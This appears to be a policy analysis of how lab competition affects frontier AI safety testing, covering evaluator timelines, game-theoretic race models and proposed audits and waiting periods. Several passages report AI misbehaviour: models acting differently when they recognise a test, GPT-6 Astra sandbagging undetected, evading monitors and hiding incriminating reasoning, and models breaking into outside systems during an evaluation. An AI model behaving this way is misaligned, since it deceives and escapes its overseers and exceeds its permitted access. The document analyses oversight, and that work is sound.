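The labs were also under pressure from the US government. Tech Brew reported that nominally voluntary government reviews were slowing releases, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the government that this was not the company's "preferred long term model". Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a government order to cut off access for foreign nationals. When the government delays several labs at once, each loses less ground to its competitors by waiting, so not all of the slower releases of 2026 are evidence that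 labs chose caution over speed.

### How long outside evaluators had

Reports by outside evaluators give the clearest record of how long testing lasted, because they often include the dates, the model version and what the evaluators could not establish.

| Model | Evaluator | Timing | Access or version | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR | Days not stated | Access through an API | Could not find the upper limit of the model's ability |
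| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | API, with reasoning visible | Relied mainly on information from Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | API | Did not assess alignment or compliance with company thresholds |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Findings dated 47 days before release | Early snapshot | Preceded a fuller assessment in October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report | Several safeguard settings | Covered only biological misuse |
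| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Report published two weeks after GPT-6.2's release | Cyber safeguards switched off | Results do not reflect the public version |

An API lets outsiders send tasks to a model without holding a copy of it. Ten business days is longer than the week METR had with GPT-4.5, but much shorter than GPT-4's six months. The time available also limits what testers can attempt. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

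For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, supplemented by its own tests. Anthropic then wrote in its system card that METR's external testing had produced findings consistent with the company's own assessment of the risk from automated AI research. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic.

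METR tested Opus 5.5 on five of its own tasks and stated that it did not aim to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold. A reader who sees "independently tested" in a system card could easily assume that METR had checked compliance. Their agreement was unpaid, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication.

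Mythos 5.2, and therefore Fable 5.2, had the longest gap between testing and release. METR found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, but it tested an early snapshot, and Anthropic could have changed the model in the almost seven weeks before release. Early testing gives a lab time to act on the findings, but someone then has to check whether they still hold for the released version, which a brief second round of testing would do.

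### A fault found in four days

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes two rounds of testing. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. Its most important finding concerned requests for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The model may refuse such requests, and OpenAI also uses separate software, called a classifier, that may block the exchange.

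With the classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in this test, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but the method could still have worked with a dangerous one. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and with the classifiers off, the updated model refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, four days before the launch.

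With full production safeguards, the model had refused all these requests throughout, so ordinary users probably would not have got the help even without the fix. The missing refusals still mattered because someone might trick the classifiers, and because OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users. The retest used the same benchmark that had exposed the fault, so if OpenAI had trained the new version on similar requests, a perfect score might not carry over to different ones. Even so, the case is good evidence that a short outside test can be useful if the evaluators have their tools ready and the lab has time to respond. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, in the middle of this work, and OpenAI still waited for the final report.

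### What automation can and cannot speed up

OpenAI defended its shorter tests in 2025 by saying that automation had made them faster. This is plausible for some tests. A thousand one-hour tasks would take 42 days if run one after another, but about an hour if run all at once. If testers spent much of GPT-4's six months of testing on work that software can now do, comparing the newer tests with that period overstates the loss of evidence. Automation works best when testers know what fault they are looking for and can easily recognise it, such as a model answering a request it should have refused.

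Preparing tests can take much longer than running them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Faster computers would not have increased the number of such flaws available. With only 20 cases, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and rerunning the same cases would not show how the model performed on other flaws.

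Models have also become too capable for some tests to measure. METR rates models by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert, and it considers its results unreliable above 16 hours. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in that range. Harder tasks take longer to prepare because evaluators have to write them, check them and find out how long they take people. If two experts each attempted 30 week-long tasks, the attempts alone would take 60 weeks of expert time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

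Another problem with alignment tests is that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic had an automated judge examine records of Mythos 5.2's behaviour in tests, along with readings of its internal activity. In 43% of the records, the judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, and that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse.

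Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies a fraction p of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2% × (1 − p).

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 43% | 1.14% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2% |

Running ten times as many automated tests would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. The 43% in Anthropic's results isn't quite the share in this formula, because it counts only cases where awareness seemed to affect a choice, and awareness may not have led the model to hide bad behaviour in those cases. Finding that share would require more realistic tests or experiments that suppress the model's awareness, and these take time to design.

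Capability scores can also be too low if a model deliberately underperforms in evaluations. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when the company's testers pushed it to evade its monitors. The finding does not show that the model does so unprompted.

If suitable tests already exist, automation therefore lets a short round of testing find known faults about as well as a long one. It helps much less with finding unfamiliar dangers or learning how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it's being tested. The labs could recover some of the lost time by building tests between releases, just as a benefits office could keep a set of verified cases ready for new software.

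### A comparative study of four companies

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to find out whether competition weakens ethical oversight. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean review that formally exists but has little effect on decisions, and distinguishes it from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible.

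Frimpong coded company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work under five headings: each company's ethics structures, their authority, the competitive pressure on the company, whether staff could escalate concerns, and the outcome. Frimpong concludes that all four companies had visible ethics structures with limited power over major decisions. At Google, the evidence was the dismissal of two prominent ethics researchers and the scattering of oversight across many departments. At OpenAI, it was the departure of safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis. At Meta, oversight often reacted to problems after launch. Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft, but still treats it as a company at risk.

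The study gives a plausible account of how pressure could weaken review. Faster development leaves less time for checks, and an ethics team that can only advise can't stop a launch. But the study's design can't show that competition weakened review. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had documented controversies, so the study can't compare them with companies that had no competition or were chosen because their oversight had worked. Google dismissed the two researchers in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the present race, so their treatment may show weak oversight but is poor evidence that the race weakened it.

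Frimpong acknowledges several of these limits. The study used only public sources, with no interviews or internal records, and one person did all the coding, so another researcher might have read the same events differently. Frimpong aimed to develop a theory rather than prove cause and effect or produce statistics for the industry. The study covers ethical oversight in general rather than the number or quality of safety tests. The cases exclude Anthropic and xAI, and Frimpong submitted the paper in June 2026, before OpenAI paused training and shelved a model.

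More direct evidence of competition's effect on safety testing would come from comparing a lab's launches close to a rival's release with its other launches. That comparison would need records like SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra, which cover only one evaluator and one model.

### Testing before employees use a model

Most of the evidence on testing time concerns the weeks before a public release, but a lab's own staff and software may use a model earlier. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during prerelease testing. Competition affects internal use too, because a better model can speed up work on the next one. A lab can start internal use without announcing a date, so outsiders would find it hard to notice if it began before testing was complete.

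OpenAI's 2025 framework required sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability. Only at the "Critical" level did it also require them during development, whether or not the company planned a release. But a model can do harm before any launch, so testing needs safeguards too. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

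OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's changes after the break-in. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the statement appeared on 18 August. The company also isolated its research computers more tightly and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

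OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said the new security standards had delayed its research. These measures are strong evidence that its requirements rose during intense competition, though it took a serious incident to prompt some of them. OpenAI still faced competition. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt an urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development" elsewhere.

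By September, OpenAI reported that it had a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra, so staff could not use the model until it had passed. This change matters because a test before public release can't prevent harm that happens earlier. OpenAI also monitors what the model does once staff are using it, but that safeguard has become less dependable, which makes the test beforehand more important. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and sometimes able to evade the internal monitors when asked to.

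The most detailed outside look at internal use is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had much more internal information than in its tests before releases, and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that confidential details could help rival developers move faster. Competition therefore kept everyone else from checking METR's conclusions against evidence that METR had been able to examine.

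## How far the public-sector evidence applies to frontier labs

Auditors, courts and journalists have documented rushed testing in public agencies far better than at frontier labs, so it is tempting to reason from one to the other:

1. Time pressure weakened testing in public agencies.
2. Frontier labs face time pressure.
3. So testing at frontier labs is weakened too.

Time pressure leads some public agencies to check less carefully. American patent examiners, for example, searched less thoroughly when they had less time. But Nevada held back its appeals tool despite a backlog, so time pressure seems to make weak testing more likely, though not inevitable.

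Labs do face time pressure, but it comes from competition rather than a statutory deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists race dynamics among the factors that make every AI risk worse, because they create pressure to release systems before adequate safety testing. This view is common among safety researchers, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. Faster testing can relieve the pressure of a statutory deadline because the date stays fixed, but if every lab halves its testing time, each is under as much pressure from its competitors as before.

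Even if both claims were wholly true, the conclusion would follow only if labs resembled agencies in whatever turned pressure into weak testing.

### What labs and agencies have in common

In both the public sector and frontier labs, the organisation that gains from launching a system usually decides what counts as enough evidence. HMRC designed its own Child Benefit checks and didn't tell the approving board that it had changed them. OpenAI's leaders can reject their own safety group's advice. Outside evaluators look at some models, but the lab decides what access they get and whether to wait for their findings.

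Both also depend on a small number of expert testers. The Home Office needed specialists to read asylum summaries, and METR needs experienced engineers to write and check tasks that take days. Money helps a lab hire them, but testing a frontier model well takes much the same skills as building one, so each lab's safety team competes for staff with its own research teams.

In both settings, the launched version can also differ from the tested one. HMRC moved a key check after its pilot, and METR tested only an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. This resemblance matters because even careful teams change a system when they repair it after an early test.

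### Where the comparison breaks down

Labs have much more technical skill than most agencies. A lab that looked for an error as basic as Robodebt's averaging would be unlikely to miss it. But skill doesn't help with a fault that nobody tests for, as OpenAI found when an update to GPT-4o made the model too flattering.

Frontier labs also release models often. A benefits agency may replace its main system once in twenty years, so it has little practice and much depends on one date. A lab can reuse its tests, and it loses less by skipping a release because another will soon be ready. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. But frequent releases can also overload the testers. If a full evaluation takes six weeks and a new model arrives every eight, one team can keep up. If the lab then starts a second line of models on the same schedule, it needs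 a second team or a shorter test.

If a model runs on the lab's own computers, the lab can withdraw it within days, whereas Robodebt ran for years. But a popular model can harm many people in that time. If a fault harmed one in 10,000 of a model's 100 million daily users each day, it would harm up to 30,000 people in three days, more than the 23,794 families whose payments HMRC suspended. Withdrawal also can't undo some harms, such as those from weapon instructions that someone has already copied.

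Once a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't withdraw them. Anyone with a copy can keep running the model and train away its safeguards. The usual argument for releasing software early and fixing it later therefore doesn't apply.

Labs have a reason to test that public agencies lack, because customers can leave a lab whose model fails, while benefit claimants can't choose another welfare office. But this applies mainly to faults that customers notice. Lawyers will stop using a chatbot that invents legal cases, but ordinary customers may never find out that it would help a stranger make a pathogen. Competition could therefore improve testing for reliability while weakening testing for rare and severe misuse.

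### Who pays for waiting

The difference that most weakens a lab's case for haste is that delay does less harm. Claimants go without money when a benefits office delays a good system, but if one lab delays a model, its existing models stay on sale and rivals serve many of the customers it loses.

Suppose a three-week test costs a lab $100 million a week in lost sales, of which $90 million goes to rivals with similar products, so society as a whole loses only about $10 million a week. The test prevents an expected $200 million of harm, but the lab would have paid for only $40 million of that, and other people would have borne the rest.

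| | For the lab | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a three-week delay | $300 million | $30 million |
| Expected harm prevented | $40 million | $200 million |
| Net result of testing | −$260 million | +$170 million |

With these invented figures, an honest manager who looked only at the company's accounts would skip a test that society badly needs. Agencies also face losses of their own, such as a minister's embarrassment or a missed savings target, so they differ from companies only in degree.

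If every lab waits at once, customers can't turn to a rival, and any benefits of the new models, in medicine for example, reach everybody later. The public therefore loses more from a rule that slows the whole industry than from a single lab's delay, although each lab loses less.

### A race between two companies

A simple game shows how companies can end up testing too little even if their managers would prefer to test more. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If they launch together, each gets 50. If one tests briefly and launches first, it gets 70 and the other 30. Faults cost a company 5 on average after a full test and 15 after a brief one.

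| | B tests fully | B tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A 45, B 45 | A 25, B 55 |
| A tests briefly | A 55, B 25 | A 35, B 35 |

If B tests fully, A earns 55 by testing briefly and 45 by testing fully. If B tests briefly, A earns 35 by testing briefly and 25 by testing fully. The same is true for B, so each company earns more by testing briefly, whatever the other does. Both therefore test briefly and earn 35, although each would have earned 45 if both had tested fully. The table leaves out harm to others, which would make the outcome worse for society but wouldn't change either company's choice.

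In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding a disaster if that team wins. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking more risks. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, a team's own safe victory is worth 1, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

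When every team knows every team's ability, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. To win, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), so taking the risk pays only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, before the runner-up could gain by taking the risk. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no team knows any team's ability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/(ne), again up to 1.

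These formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Abilities unknown | Abilities known |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 53% |

In the model, more teams and more hostility between them increase the danger. Surprisingly, so does knowing each other's abilities, because teams in a close race can see that it's close and cut their safety further. Published benchmark scores might have this effect on labs. The model's percentages aren't reliable estimates for real companies, since it assumes a single race with one winner, while labs launch repeatedly and several can make money at once. It also assumes that a disaster hurts the winner as much as anyone, but a company can sometimes leave others with most of the damage.

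### When competition need not reduce safety

In the two-company game, competition leads to less testing because launching first gains 20, while a brief test adds only 10 to the cost of faults. Suppose customers or courts punished faults more heavily, so that they cost 30 on average after a brief test. If its rival tested fully, a company would earn 40 by testing briefly and launching first, but 45 by testing fully. Testing fully would also earn more if the rival tested briefly (25 against 20). The companies would compete just as hard, but neither would gain by cutting tests.

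Repeated launches can also help keep companies testing. Suppose each company promises to test fully for as long as the other does. Breaking the promise gains 10 once and loses 10 in every later round, so a company does at least as well by keeping it if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. This works only if each company can see whether the other has really tested. It also fails if the companies come to believe that the next model will decide the whole race, as some people at the labs seem to.

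*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a less formal way that competition can raise standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is also "very real". He has an obvious interest in this account, and gives no figures. It is plausible for practices that applicants can see, such as publishing a safety policy, but they can't easily tell whether a lab ran a dangerous-capability test for three weeks or three days.

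Buyers may also want safety for their own reasons. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider whether smaller wars would lead armies to rush poorly controlled AI into use. They think this is plausible only if safety requires giving up a lot of speed or capability, and if that loss outweighs an army's preference for weapons that behave predictably. They treat the idea as speculative and don't try to estimate the size of the effect. The same two conditions apply to commercial labs, which are under less pressure to cut tests if a safer model is also the one that does what customers ask.

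### A waiting period between models

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a US law that would partly change the deadline, the tester and the payoff. It would require risk assessments and outside audits, and place evaluators inside the labs. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the law would also let the government block training or releases. Its most unusual provision is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

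The wait is meant to keep AI from developing its successors faster than people can check them. Suppose each model halves the time needed to build the next, so that four generations take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, or 225 in all. Three waits of 75 days would double the total to 450. Without them, the fourth model would arrive 15 days after the third, leaving no time for a long evaluation of either. The lab could still work with older models during each wait, so the waits would add less than 225 days.

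Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the race with other labs. That fits the two-company game, since a lab that waits alone bears the whole disadvantage. Amodei says the period may grow. Two weeks is about as long as METR's recent evaluations, so it leaves time for one outside review but hardly any for repairs and a retest. Sixty days would leave time for all three. Anthropic also postponed the first main stage of training for its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. That is a bigger concession than the 14 days, but a lab can go back on a promise more easily than it can ignore a law.

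The proposal has two gaps as a remedy for weak testing. First, it restricts only the use of a model to build its successor, so a lab could still sell the model on the first day and would still be rewarded for launching early. Second, a wait doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time to test the model. Robodebt's managers had plenty of time to evaluate their pilot and didn't. The wait would do more good if it ended only when an outside evaluator had finished. Someone would also have to check that the lab wasn't secretly using the model to build its successor, which is a good reason to combine the wait with evaluators who work inside the company.

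### The objection from regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen report that he argued "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the many businesses that build small custom models can't.

The same audit would burden a small company more than a large one. At $5 million, it would take half the revenue of a company earning $10 million a year, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one earning $10 billion. How strong the objection is depends on which companies have to pay. Amodei's outline is for frontier models, and a law that applied only above a high threshold of capability or spending would exempt most small developers. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that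 people can download and alter, so the threshold would involve a trade-off.

This objection also applies less to the waiting period than to the audits, because the audits are a fixed cost, while the waiting period most hurts the lab with the strongest new model. In late 2026, that might well be Anthropic. Even if Amodei hoped to gain from the law, that would only show that someone other than the labs should write the details, not that the law was bad.

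Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability would change the payoff directly by making the lab pay for more of the harm, as in the version of the game where brief tests lose money. The European Union's strict product liability rules, due to take effect on 9 December 2026, may provide some evidence about how well this works. Liability works well for harms that a court can trace to one product and that the company can afford to pay for. It is much weaker against a disaster, because a company can't lose more than it owns and damages come too late for the people harmed.

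### Auditors and controls by January

The White House has so far relied on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the following, as listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

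| Commitment | Deadline | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | 28 days |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | 28 days |
| Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | 28 days |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | 59 days |
| Aim for an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | 59 days |

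Auditors would change who does the testing, which addresses one of the main weaknesses that labs share with agencies. If they published enough, they could also let rivals see whether a lab was keeping a promise to test fully. But each company hires its own auditor, and as Stan points out, nothing specifies when the auditor must finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and so stands to gain from strict accreditation, but the question is fair when the client chooses and pays the examiner.

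The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended and to stop them from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. But the standards are internal, so the companies may still be deciding for themselves what counts as passing. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so they could help improve the standards or could start work with nothing definite to audit against.

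These safeguards are also being built to short deadlines. Four weeks over the end of the year is little time to find an independent auditor who understands frontier models, and six companies will be looking at once. A lab might choose whoever is available or agree to a narrow audit to meet the date. Federal prisons had far longer to prepare their risk score and still launched it with the wrong points on the forms. However, the September promises had no dates, and without a deadline the companies might have put the work off.

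A control built in a hurry is most dangerous if people trust it before anyone has tested it. A lab could test its monitoring in a few days by planting 50 forbidden actions in its records and counting the alerts. Even if the monitors caught all 50, by the rule of three they could still miss up to 6% of actions of that kind, so the lab would need to test more cases before relying on them heavily. None of the published dates comes with a requirement to run such a test, or to hold back a model until its controls have passed one.
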